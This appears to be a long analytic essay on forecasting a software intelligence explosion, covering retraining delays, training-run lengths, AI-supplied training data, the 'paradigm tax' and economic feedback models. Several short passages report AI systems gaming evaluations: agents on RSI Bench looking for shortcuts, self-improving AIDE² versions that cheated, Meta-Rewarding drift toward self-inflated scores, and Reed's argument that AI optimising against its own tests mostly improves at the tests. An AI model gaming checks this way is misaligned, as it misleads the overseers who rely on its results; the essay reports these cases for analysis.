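Accounting for retraining time changes the exponent in the growth law from λ − β to (λ − β)/(1 + λ − β). A positive exponent stays positive, so retraining slows the acceleration but does not stop it. With Chan and colleagues' figures and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 23 months instead of 17.

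The follow-up paper included this adjustment in a simulation with many different parameter values. The chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year was 57 per cent with retraining and 56 per cent without. For ten years of progress, it was 19 per cent with retraining and 17 per cent without. Retraining didn't lower these chances, partly because the adjustment also works in reverse. When progress slows, developers can train each model for longer, so the pace falls more gradually. Another reason is that Forethought's estimate of the initial speed of software progress already accounted for today's training times.

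### A simulation that starts with a 100-day run

Davidson's second method gave a much larger delay. He built a spreadsheet in which a company has just used 10^29 operations over 100 days to train an AI system that can do all of the company's research. In this scenario, software efficiency is doubling about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025.

In the version with retraining, half of the compute from that run goes to research and half to further training of the same system. Each new algorithm makes later training more effective but adds nothing to the training of the first 100 days. After 60 days, one new operation is worth four old ones, yet total effective training has risen only from 10^29 to 1.6 × 10^29. It reaches 2.5 × 10^29 after 100 days and 1.3 × 10^30 after 200. The AI researchers' productivity rises in proportion to this total. (The text of the note gives a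 100-fold gain after 200 days, but these figures imply 13-fold.)

In the version without retraining, every new algorithm raises productivity immediately. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite, the point at which the equations stop making sense. If λ is 1, the table's rows correspond to r values of 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 3.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | First doubling with fixed labour (months) | No retraining | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
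|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion about three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months unless training runs have become much shorter by the time it begins, or gains that need no retraining are large.

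### Why the two methods disagree

The methods differ in how long training takes when full automation arrives. The argument about doublings assumes that developers shorten their runs as progress speeds up, so a 100-day run takes 10 days by the time software progress is ten times faster. In the spreadsheet, the company reaches that pace while its training runs still take 100 days, so the first retrained systems arrive late compared with everything else. The spreadsheet is the better guide if automation comes suddenly, and the argument about doublings is better if it comes gradually.

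Developers would have a reason to shorten their runs. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* considers a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting later means less training time but better chips, methods or funding. If these improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length ℓ yields effective compute proportional to

ℓ × e^(−gℓ)

which is highest when ℓ = 1/g. With compute for training runs growing at a rate of 1.31 a year, the best length is 0.76 years, or about nine months. If software efficiency doubled every month, as in Davidson's spreadsheet, g would be 8.3 and the best length would be 44 days. A company that chose its run length this way would start the explosion between Davidson's two cases, with a slowdown of between two and three times.

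However, companies may not choose the length of training runs this way. The LessWrong post *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* finds that past runs were shorter than nearly all of the formula's upper limits, but that two of the formula's assumptions are false. Epoch AI estimates that the duration of frontier runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach the nine-month limit around 2027. Runs have lengthened while progress has sped up, which is the opposite of what the argument about doublings assumes.

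### How long training takes now

Davidson used three months as the length of a frontier training run in 2025. The largest companies rarely publish how long their runs take. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for Astra, in its largest run up to then, but does not report how long the run took.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model with 32 billion parameters that took about 56 days to train on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. About 47 of those days went to pretraining and related stages, and nine to fine-tuning and RL. The main pretraining stage covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 10^24 operations. At the same speed per chip, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about 39 days. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of its 2026 models, so a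 company with that many chips available could already train such models in well under 100 days.

New models appear more often than these durations suggest. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted 24 flagship releases from seven companies in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. That is an average of one release per company every 15 weeks in 2025 and every 8 weeks in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that since February 2024 the typical leader on Epoch AI's capabilities index has held first place for about seven weeks.

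Release dates are weak evidence of how long retraining takes, because a release does not have to involve a new pretraining run. Weeks or months also often pass between the end of training and the announcement, according to Epoch AI. A company could use the model for its own research during that time, if it is willing to do so before testing is complete.

### Overlapping runs and continued training

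Companies work on several models at once, so the time between releases can be shorter than a training run. In his argument about doublings, Davidson assumes that research stops while the model trains, though he acknowledges that the two would overlap in reality. With overlap, the company keeps making discoveries during a 100-day run, but the AI researchers making them are still the previous generation, so there is still a delay before a discovery makes the researchers better.

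Companies can also continue training an existing model. Ettinger and colleagues produced version 3.1 of their reasoning model with 21 more days of RL, without repeating the previous 47 days of training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved on 3.5 Sonnet with almost no change in pretraining loss, so the improvement probably needed little new pretraining either.

Davidson's spreadsheet assumes continued training, although the title of his note refers to retraining "from scratch". Suppose a new algorithm makes each day of training worth four old days, and the company wants the equivalent of 200 old days. Continuing from the original 100-day run takes 25 more days, while starting from scratch takes 50. A company has to start from scratch if the new algorithm requires a network design that cannot use the old parameters. Ege Erdil made a version of the spreadsheet in which every generation starts from scratch.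 Davidson links to it without giving its results, but under the same assumptions the explosion should take longer than in his table.

Gains that need no training have the opposite effect. Davidson lists better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model, and perhaps fine-tuning, which is a short training run. The follow-up paper raises its estimate of r by 45 per cent to account for improvements after pretraining, but says their returns may diminish strongly while the underlying model stays the same. A real explosion would combine immediate and delayed gains, so in the spreadsheet's central case it would last between 5 and 16 months.

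All of these estimates assume that developers can keep making training faster. A training run is a series of updates, each starting from the parameters that the last one produced. Suppose a run of 18 trillion tokens uses 60 million tokens per update, and each update takes at least two seconds (the update size and time are invented). The run needs 300,000 updates, so it takes at least about a week, however many chips the company has. This limit would not affect a 100-day run, but the run would reach it after its length was halved four times. Davidson says that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers cannot make training parallel enough.

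### Shorter runs process fewer tokens

With a fixed number of chips, training compute is proportional to the length of the run. Since T = 6ND, halving the run without changing the model's size also halves the number of training tokens. The table's baseline is a compute-optimal run of 10^26 operations, which uses about 18 trillion tokens and is assumed to take 100 days. The last column shows how much more each token must contribute to keep the loss the same.

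| Length of run | Tokens processed | Value needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 18 trillion | 1× |
| 50 days | 9 trillion | 2× |
| 25 days | 4.5 trillion | 4× |
| 10 days | 1.8 trillion | 10× |

Better data or greater sample efficiency could supply the extra value, but a larger model could not, because using more parameters to make up for missing text takes more total compute and so lengthens the training run.

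Software progress could also come from making better use of parameters. A model half the size could then process all 18 trillion tokens in 50 days and reach the same loss. Davidson does not specify whether the sixth doubling in his argument comes from better data or better use of parameters. If better data is the main source of software progress and it runs out, developers lose a way to shorten training as well as a way to improve the model.

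Shorter training runs make a shortage of text less serious, because each new model needs fewer tokens and can reuse those used to train earlier models. Shorter runs do not reduce the need for new material, such as harder RL tasks, and they leave the company less time to produce it before each run. Whether AI can write material good enough to train its successors is a separate question.

### Time for generating data and running RL episodes

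Generating data adds to the delay if it has to happen between one training run and the next. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a small project, generating and judging the training data took three to five days for each model size. A company can do this work in advance if an older model is good enough to write the data. If only the newest model can write tasks of the right difficulty, generation cannot start until that model exists.

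Generating data uses chips even when a company does it in advance. If a filter accepts one token in ten, generation can raise total compute 4.3-fold. On the same chips, a 100-day training run then takes the equivalent of 430 days, and software efficiency must double about twice to bring that back to 100. According to the follow-up paper, its forecasts may be too aggressive because generating high-quality data could require significant compute that developers did not need in the past.

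RL is harder to prepare in advance, because the model learns from its own attempts. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generating attempts took 81 per cent of a typical training step for the smaller model and 87 per cent for the larger one. The larger model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit, and waiting for these took most of the time. Developers can update the model before the slowest attempts finish, but it then learns partly from attempts by a slightly older version of itself.

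Calendar time can be a larger obstacle than compute. In *EngGPT2* (2026), the stages after pretraining, excluding a short one for long documents, used about 6 per cent of the GPU-hours but took 17 of the project's 41 days. These stages ran on far fewer chips than pretraining, so part of that time reflects how the team used its hardware.

Some delays in training stay the same length when software improves. Suppose an RL run has 300 updates and each attempt includes an hour-long test of a program. If each update must finish before the next begins, the run takes at least 12.5 days. If each attempt instead includes a day-long laboratory experiment, the run takes at least 300 days. Davidson's sixth doubling halves the computation time but does not shorten the experiment.

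A takeoff model should therefore include the time for RL episodes in the retraining delay, and separate out the time that faster software cannot shorten. If a 100-day cycle includes 10 days of unavoidable waiting, a company cannot complete cycles more than ten times as fast. Progress could still accelerate beyond that, but only if each new generation brought a larger improvement than the last.

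## Whether AI can supply its own data during an intelligence explosion

People still supply much of the training data that improves each new AI model. In a software intelligence explosion (SIE), where AI improves AI software on roughly fixed hardware, AI systems would soon surpass human experts' knowledge of AI research. They would then have to produce their own training data.

Tom Davidson concluded in a September 2026 piece for Forethought that a lack of data would slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. He would be surprised if it made the explosion take more than twice as long, though he based the factor of two on judgement, not calculation. His claim about acceleration depends on whether the lack of data gets worse as AI improves.

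### What gets harder once AI overtakes its teachers

Davidson dates the start of an SIE to the point when a company's AI systems, working alone, would make a year's worth of progress as fast as its human researchers would without modern AI. He guesses that people and AI working together would supply ten times as much research labour as either would alone. If labour accounts for half of software progress and compute for the rest, software would then improve about three times as fast (the square root of ten).

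Davidson doesn't expect a shortage in the quantity of data during a software intelligence explosion. Forecasts of such an explosion extrapolate gains in software efficiency, which reduce the need for data as well as compute. Researchers can also run a thousand experiments on the same text, and with compute fixed, a company could not process vastly more tokens. This reasoning works for text but not for reinforcement learning, where a model learns little from tasks it has already mastered and needs harder ones. Davidson treats harder tasks as an improvement in data quality.

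Quality becomes a problem at what he calls the "human-quality ceiling", the best data that developers can easily get from experts or from things people have built. Until now, developers have improved their data by moving it closer to this ceiling. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Above the ceiling, there are no better experts to copy. An AI system would have to spend a long time thinking about a problem, and its successor would then learn to reach the same answer directly. This can work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and people already build RL tasks they could not solve themselves. But this method takes more compute than copying an expert.

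New techniques create a shortage of relevant training data. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it, rather than from the paper that introduced it. When AI invents the transformer's successor, the only text about it will be what AI has written. A few papers would not be enough, since models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. AI could therefore be worse than people at using the techniques it invents, even if it matches them on older ones. Davidson calls this handicap the "paradigm tax". A company can reduce it by generating a large and varied body of text about each new technique, or by making its models better at learning from little data. It could also avoid promising techniques that its models would struggle to use, but this slows progress too.

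Writing the text would take little compute. Suppose it takes a million documents of 1,000 tokens each to teach a technique, and a model with 100 billion parameters has to write ten documents for each one that passes a filter. By the compute formula for synthetic data, this would take 2 × 10^21 operations, or 0.002 per cent of a training run of 10^26. But the documents also need to contain something worth learning. If each of the million documents reported a real experiment that took 10^20 operations, about enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters, the million experiments would together take as much compute as the whole training run.

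### A constant handicap and a growing one

Let h be the number of times slower software progress becomes when AI has to supply its own data. The growth law is then

(1/A) dA/dt = δK^λ A^(λ−β) / h

If the handicap h is constant, it slows progress by the same factor at every level of software efficiency. In one of Davidson's examples, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. A handicap of 1.5 stretches these periods to 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first. Progress accelerates if λ − β is positive, with or without a constant handicap.

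Now suppose the handicap grows with software efficiency, as A^κ. The law becomes

(1/A) dA/dt = δK^λ A^(λ−β−κ)

and acceleration stops once κ reaches λ − β. Davidson's earlier estimate was that the pace of progress doubles after about five doublings of A, which means that λ − β is 0.2. Since 2^0.2 is about 1.15, a handicap that grows by 15 per cent with each doubling of software efficiency is enough to end the acceleration. With Chan and colleagues' λ and β, it would have to grow by 31 per cent. If the pace takes 20 doublings of A to double, less than 4 per cent is enough. These figures cover only the difficulty that data adds on top of the usual diminishing returns to research, which β already includes.

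The table shows ten doublings of A with λ − β = 0.2. Without a handicap, the first doubling takes one month.

| Handicap | First doubling (months) | Tenth doubling (months) | All ten (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.29 | 5.8 |
| Constant at 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.43 | 8.7 |
| Starts at 1, grows 10% per doubling | 1.0 | 0.68 | 8.3 |
| Starts at 1, grows 15% per doubling | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Starts at 1, grows 25% per doubling | 1.0 | 2.1 | 15 |

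With 15 per cent growth, the ten doublings take 1.7 times as long as without a handicap. This is within Davidson's factor of two, yet progress no longer accelerates. He could therefore be right about the delay over a thousandfold improvement in software and still be wrong about acceleration. The difference would become obvious over 20 doublings, which would take 2.8 times as long.

### Handicaps that level off

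Davidson argues that the handicap is the same at every stage because no human writing exists about any new technique. But when AI first goes beyond human techniques, human texts still contain nearly everything it needs to know, so the handicap starts small. It grows as AI's own inventions accumulate and the useful share of those texts falls, and it levels off only when that share is close to zero.

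If the handicap rises from 1 to 2 over five doublings of A and then stays there, it grows by 15 per cent per doubling, so the pace of progress stays flat until the rise ends and then accelerates again. If the handicap instead rises to 4 over the same five doublings, the pace halves before it starts to climb again. People living through either period could easily mistake it for the end of the explosion.

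Davidson expects the paradigm tax to disappear eventually, because an AI system that learns as efficiently as a person could master a new technique from a short write-up. He also says acceleration could become stronger. If data has been getting steadily harder to improve as it approached the human-quality ceiling, past estimates of β already include that difficulty, and β would fall if the difficulty stopped growing above the ceiling. If it accounted for 0.1 of β, for instance, λ − β would rise from 0.2 to 0.3, and the pace would double after 3.3 doublings of A instead of five. Davidson thinks a sudden jump in difficulty at the ceiling is more likely, but he notes that data in many fields is already close to the ceiling, so the jump is probably small if software progress in those fields has not slowed.

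A steadily rising cost of data would also take time to matter, because data is only part of the cost of research. Suppose producing data takes 20 per cent of a company's compute, as some people in the industry guess, and its cost relative to everything else rises by 30 per cent with each doubling of A. The total cost rises by 6 per cent at the first doubling. This rate climbs as data becomes a larger share of the total, reaching 15 per cent after about six doublings. If λ − β is 0.2, progress would speed up about as expected at first, then begin to slow before software became a hundred times more efficient.

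### Skills that people learn by doing research

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, doubts that AI could get the data it needs for research at all. He told Transformer that AI research involves many skills that take real-world experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of research programmes and running enormous compute clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run, so learning more efficiently would not make up for the missing data. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and further delays that could add up to several years.

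The TSMC example is about making chips, which an SIE does not require because its hardware stays roughly fixed. For software research, Davidson has the good reply that an AI company is the workplace where the skills are used, so it can see where its AI researchers fail and build demonstrations, tests and RL environments for those failures. It can also gather experience faster than a person can. If a step forward takes 1,000 experiments, one researcher might take part in ten of them, but the company can train its next model on records of all 1,000.

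Research experience goes out of date as the field advances. *You Can't Skip Exploration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even the best reasoner would have to experiment to make discoveries, and that good experiments depend on research taste. If a company's chips can run 1,000 useful experiments a month and software efficiency doubles every month, its AI researchers can learn from 1,000 experiments per doubling. If software efficiency doubles every week, they can learn from only about 230. With less experience at each stage, they could make worse choices about what to try next.

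A handicap of this kind grows because progress is fast and would shrink if the pace fell, so it cannot turn acceleration into a slowdown. If the handicap is proportional to the pace of progress, the exponent λ − β falls by half, from 0.2 to 0.1, and the pace doubles after ten doublings of A instead of five.

Unavoidable waiting has a stronger effect. Suppose each of the two steps in Davidson's example also required two months of experience that nobody could speed up. The steps would then take six months and three months instead of four and one, and acceleration would fade as later steps approached two months each. It is uncertain how much of AI research requires such waiting. Small training experiments finish in hours, but a company may not know for months whether a new kind of model is reliable over long projects.

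### Whether a closed company can tell that it is improving

Automated researchers also need to know whether their changes are improvements. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) predicts that a company whose AI optimises against its own tests would mostly get better at the tests. He points to SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, where the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. His essay is mainly about whether automated research would soon produce superhuman ability in other fields, but the objection also applies within AI research. He argues that automated researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell which of two learning algorithms is better.

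Davidson answers that the company could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, such as maths and programming, and test it on very different ones, such as accounting software or a complicated video game. Learning algorithms often transfer well between tasks, even though trained networks rarely do. For example, AlphaZero's learning method worked for both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go. This strategy would catch an algorithm that works only on the tasks it was designed for, but not an error that all the tests share, which is likely if the same AI judge grades them all.

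Herbie Bradley, whose distinction between data quantity, quality and coverage Davidson uses, warns against modelling AI companies "as a black box separate from the world" (quoted in Reed). Companies could do without outside data if their models could simulate the world accurately enough, but many researchers doubt that they can. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. Their company, Oak Lab, is building AI that learns from its own experience, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

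AI research depends less on simulation than most work does, because training a small model is a real experiment and the loss it reaches is a real result. The limits of simulation matter more for testing whether a finished model would be useful in a hospital or a factory, and therefore for how quickly an intelligence explosion would spread to other work.

### Whether AI must first learn as efficiently as people

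A reader of Davidson's article at Forethought suggested that a software intelligence explosion (SIE) may be difficult or impossible until AI has roughly human sample efficiency, because research taste has to keep up with a changing field, and a system that needs a huge number of examples would always be behind.

Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Larger models would not close this gap, because under the loss law extra parameters can replace only a limited amount of text. Patel also doubts that developers have made much progress on sample efficiency in recent years. They have mostly collected more and better data, including demonstrations by hundreds of experts for each skill. He leaves open whether AI without human-level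 sample efficiency could do the remaining research.

Davidson thinks AI will match human researchers while still learning much less efficiently than they do, because it will be faster, more knowledgeable and far more numerous. People could keep doing the parts of research that have little data. Without human help, AI could get by through testing constantly and thinking at length, though this would hold it back.

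Sample efficiency is also a good target for automated research because it is easy to measure and can be tested in small models. Training a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, as Kim and colleagues did, takes about 4 × 10^17 operations per pass, so a company could run more than 200 million such experiments with the compute of one 10^26-operation training run. A method that works in small models may still fail in large ones, and learning to predict text from little data is different from learning research taste from a few experiments. But AI systems would not need to be as sample-efficient as humans to start working on the problem.

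The explosion would begin later if the reader is right, but a lack of data would slow it much less, because its AI researchers could learn each new technique from a short write-up. If Davidson is right, it could begin earlier and go through a slow first phase.

### Losses when many copies do the research

Even with enough data, many copies of one AI model might add little. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that similar models tend to propose the same solutions, so each additional one contributes less. He compares this to Amdahl's law from computer design, under which the part of a task that cannot be done in parallel limits the total speed-up. If 5 per cent of a project must happen in sequence, no number of agents can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one. Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

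This kind of loss lowers λ, so it can end acceleration, unlike a constant handicap. Forethought's simulation of an SIE used values of about 0.3 for λ and 0.12 for β. With that λ, ten times as much research labour doubles the pace of progress. If the AI researchers duplicated so much of one another's work that ten times as many raised the pace by less than about a third, λ would be below β and progress would slow down.

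Copies of one model may also produce repetitive training data, which would hurt RL because it benefits most from varied environments. Ten thousand copies could probably build plenty of environments, but fewer kinds than developers can now base on software written by many different people. A company could offset this by training several different models or by starting each copy from a different real program. Neither method has an obvious limit in programming, where varied software is plentiful.

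Lambert also objects that agents are good at improving a single number, such as the loss on a test set, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together in one model. And he thinks people will continue to decide how companies use billions of dollars' worth of compute. This is a reasonable forecast for the next few years, but an SIE by definition begins after AI can do most of the research, so the forecast bears more on when an explosion starts than on whether it would accelerate.

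### Evidence from current systems

AI models have improved by learning from their own output, but experiments have not yet shown these gains accelerating. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, describes the system AIDE², which ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successively better versions of itself. The later versions also did better on unfamiliar tasks and cheated less often. But nobody has shown that they were better than the first version at producing further improvements, which an accelerating explosion would require.

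The overview also reports that in Meta-Rewarding, a method in which a model grades its own answers and then grades its grading, the model drifted towards giving high scores. Such errors can accumulate. In the earlier example of a filter for synthetic data, about 91 per cent of the accepted answers were right. If drift doubled the filter's rate of accepting wrong answers in each generation, only 56 per cent of the accepted answers would be right after three generations. The handicap would then grow with every generation instead of levelling off.

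This drift does not happen when something outside the model checks its output, such as a computer running a program. For parts of AI research with such a check, such as speeding up code and lowering loss, the evidence favours a handicap that levels off. For example, Yu and Xiong's generator worked almost as well when they built it from the student model, although other models judged its output. Qin and colleagues' results for larger models are evidence against this, but they tested only simple paraphrasing.

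Choosing what to research has no comparable check. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with its answers 77 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time at maximum effort and 48 per cent at low effort, while guessing would give 50 per cent. If even experts often disagree about which proposal is better, an AI judge trained on their preferences gives a noisy signal. The results of the research would give a better signal, but getting them requires running the experiments.

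Broader tests also show that AI research ability is uneven. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from AI development, including choosing training data and building better evaluators. Each task starts from a working method, and the score is how much of the gap between that method and a theoretically perfect result the agent closes. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 29.7 per cent, up from 24.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent. The agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts.

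A perfect result is often impossible, so these scores do not measure how far the agents are from human researchers. Each attempt also had at most 12 hours on one H100 or the equivalent, which is very little for pretraining. Still, the results are relevant to the paradigm tax because the agents made real progress in infrastructure and post-training but very little in pretraining, where a successor to the transformer would probably have to outperform it.

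AI has nevertheless begun to speed up research at the companies that build it. METR credited AI with about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though with substantial uncertainty. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. The estimate also provides little evidence about whether AI can supply its own data, because Anthropic's models still learn from human writing, human code and human experts.

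None of these results gives a value for κ. To measure it, a company could train several generations of a small model, with each generation producing all the new training data for the next, and record how much compute each doubling of software efficiency takes. It would then repeat the experiment with fresh human data at every step. If the ratio of the first experiment's compute to the second's stayed the same across generations, the handicap would be constant. If the ratio rose by 15 per cent with every doubling, self-supplied data would be enough to end the acceleration in Davidson's median case.

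## Data produced by using AI in the economy

AI companies can build training material for their own research, but data on most other work has to come from people doing that work. As the economy uses more AI, it may record more of what people and machines do, and developers could train better AI on those records. Two economic models include this feedback and treat data as a separate variable. Cunningham and colleagues study whether the feedback could accelerate AI progress, and Farboodi and colleagues study which tasks AI would take over and how soon.

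### Three feedback loops

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI capability (C) depends on software efficiency (A), training compute (T) and data (D). Capability raises research effort (R) and output (Y), which can stand for a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue.

Each link has an elasticity. For example, ε_CA is the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The table shows how these elasticities combine into three loops, where r is the returns to software research and m is compute's share of research spending.

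| Loop | What happens | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Better software makes AI more capable, which adds research effort and improves software again | r × ε_RC × ε_CA |
| Training | More capable AI raises output, which brings more training compute and data and makes AI more capable | ε_YC × (ε_CT + ε_CD) |
| Research compute | Better software raises capability and output, which pays for more experiments and AI researchers | r × ε_CA × ε_YC × m |

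If the three strengths add up to more than 1, AI progress keeps accelerating even with a constant number of human researchers. In the simplest growth law, which has only the software loop, research effort rises in proportion to A, so the condition reduces to r > 1.

Data appears only in the training loop, through ε_CD. According to the loss law, this elasticity is zero for a developer with all the text it wants, because with fixed compute, training on more text requires a smaller model, and the two effects cancel. For a developer with only a quarter of the compute-optimal amount of text, 1 per cent more text helps about 1.6 times as much as 1 per cent more compute. The shortage therefore makes data from the economy more valuable, but it also reduces the benefit of extra compute by about 45 per cent, if capability tracks the reducible loss. Better software works much like extra compute in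 this model, so the software loop weakens too.

The condition also assumes that 1 per cent more output brings 1 per cent more new data. A growing law firm produces more documents, but an AI company can train on them only if the firm shares them.

### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of only the software loop, partly because they expect the loops through the economy to be slower. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. A 1 per cent rise in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so the loop's strength exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than 15 per cent.

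The estimate of the actual effect starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, the software loop has a strength of about 0.6, which is too weak to sustain acceleration.

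The 9 per cent figure is probably too high. Engineers may overestimate their own speed-up, and faster engineers still need compute for experiments. If labour accounts for half of research effort, a fourfold speed-up in labour only doubles total research effort, an increase of about 4 per cent per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho now estimates, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent. If half of past software progress came from data improvements that developers cannot repeat, r is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 31 per cent. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, in a note published by METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The effect of each point also seems to be growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more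 than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

The strength of the other two loops, training and research compute, depends on what counts as output. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while the index has recently risen about 15 points a year. If better AI caused all of this growth, each point would raise revenue by about 7 per cent. With two-thirds of research spending going to compute, these two loops would add about 0.8, even with no contribution from data, and the total would be 1.4. The true figure is lower, because revenue also grows when customers adopt existing AI.

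The same loops are tiny so far for the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, who expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 per cent over three years. At that rate, the two loops add about 0.002.

Nobody can yet calculate how much data contributes. Spending figures would help, because a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity. If it spent a tenth as much on data as on training compute, ε_CD would be about a tenth of ε_CT. But Cunningham and colleagues found "minimal existing estimates of data spend by labs", and the estimate of $7 billion a year for the industry covers only outside vendors. This method would also miss records that a company gets free from its users.

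### Better at research, but not at everything else

The software loop depends on AI being good at improving algorithms, not at nursing or sales. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which speeds up AI research, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability affects whether software progress accelerates.

Broad capability accelerates only if software progress keeps carrying over to other work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the growth rate of software efficiency rises by 15 per cent with each doubling of A, but the benefit to other fields falls by 19 per cent because AI lacks data on them. Broad capability then grows about 7 per cent more slowly after each doubling, even though AI research is speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration in narrow capability is more likely in the near term, and that it would also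 benefit other fields where results are easy to check, such as mathematics and games.

They have not yet combined this split with the loops through the economy. If they did, the training loop would depend on broad capability, because that is what raises output. An AI system that only improved algorithms would produce little new data about other work.

### Separate data for every task

Farboodi and colleagues replace the single D with a separate stock of data for each task. People do every task with constant productivity, while AI's productivity at task i is

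f_i × D_i^η

D_i is the amount of data on the task, and f_i measures how useful that data is. The exponent η, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly returns diminish. If η is 0.5, AI needs four times as much data to become twice as productive.

Each task goes to people or to AI, whichever is cheaper. Work on a task adds to the data for that task whether people or AI do it, so workers help to train their replacements. The data never goes out of date.

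Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, not between compute and data. It is low in a hospital, which needs both diagnosis and nursing. AI eventually takes over every task if

σ ≤ 1/η

Among the tasks that AI already does, firms allocate capital according to productivity, and each task's output is proportional to its productivity raised to the power σ. New data on task i is therefore proportional to D_i^(ση), where D_i is the existing data on that task. If ση is less than 1, tasks with little data catch up because their data grows faster in percentage terms. If ση is more than 1, tasks with a lot of data pull further ahead, capital concentrates on them, and people may keep the other tasks forever.

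### An example with two tasks

Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, processing invoices and inspecting buildings, and η is 0.5. Capital and labour are equal and constant. AI matches a person at a task once it has ten years' worth of data, where one year's worth is what people produce by doing the task for a year. It starts with 40 years' worth on invoices and 0.4 on inspections. This makes it twice as productive as a person at invoices and a fifth as productive at inspections, so AI processes the invoices and people inspect the buildings.

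The table shows the time until AI begins to take over inspections. In the last column, a tenth of the invoice data is also useful for inspections.

| σ between the tasks | Years without spillovers | Years with 10% spillovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 39 | 21 |
| 3 | never | 60 |

When σ is 0.5, processing more invoices is of little use without more inspections. Capital becomes cheap relative to labour, and firms start using AI for inspections once it is half as productive as a person. When σ is 2, firms wait until AI is twice as productive as a person at inspections, because it is still valuable for processing invoices. When σ is 3, the economy keeps shifting towards invoices, and AI never becomes good enough at inspections for firms to move it there.

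Spillovers can remove this limit. Farboodi and colleagues prove that if data from each task helps with every other task, directly or through a chain of related tasks, AI eventually takes over every task for any value of σ. The model does not establish how strong real spillovers are, and the evidence on whether RL in one field helps in others is mixed.

Strong spillovers within a small group of tasks can delay automation elsewhere. For example, if data from different kinds of programming made AI much better at all programming, capital would be worth more there and would take longer to move to other work.

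Firms in the model do not collect data for its own sake, and they ignore the benefit their data brings to others. Farboodi and colleagues find that when σ is below 1/η, a planner would at first put more capital than the market does into tasks with little data. This would lower output at first but build up the missing data sooner. Real AI companies already do something similar when they pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce training data.

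### A slow end or an explosion

Even when AI eventually takes over everything, the last tasks can take very long. With a fixed amount of capital, σ below 1/η and no spillovers, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls in proportion to

t^(−η/(1−η))

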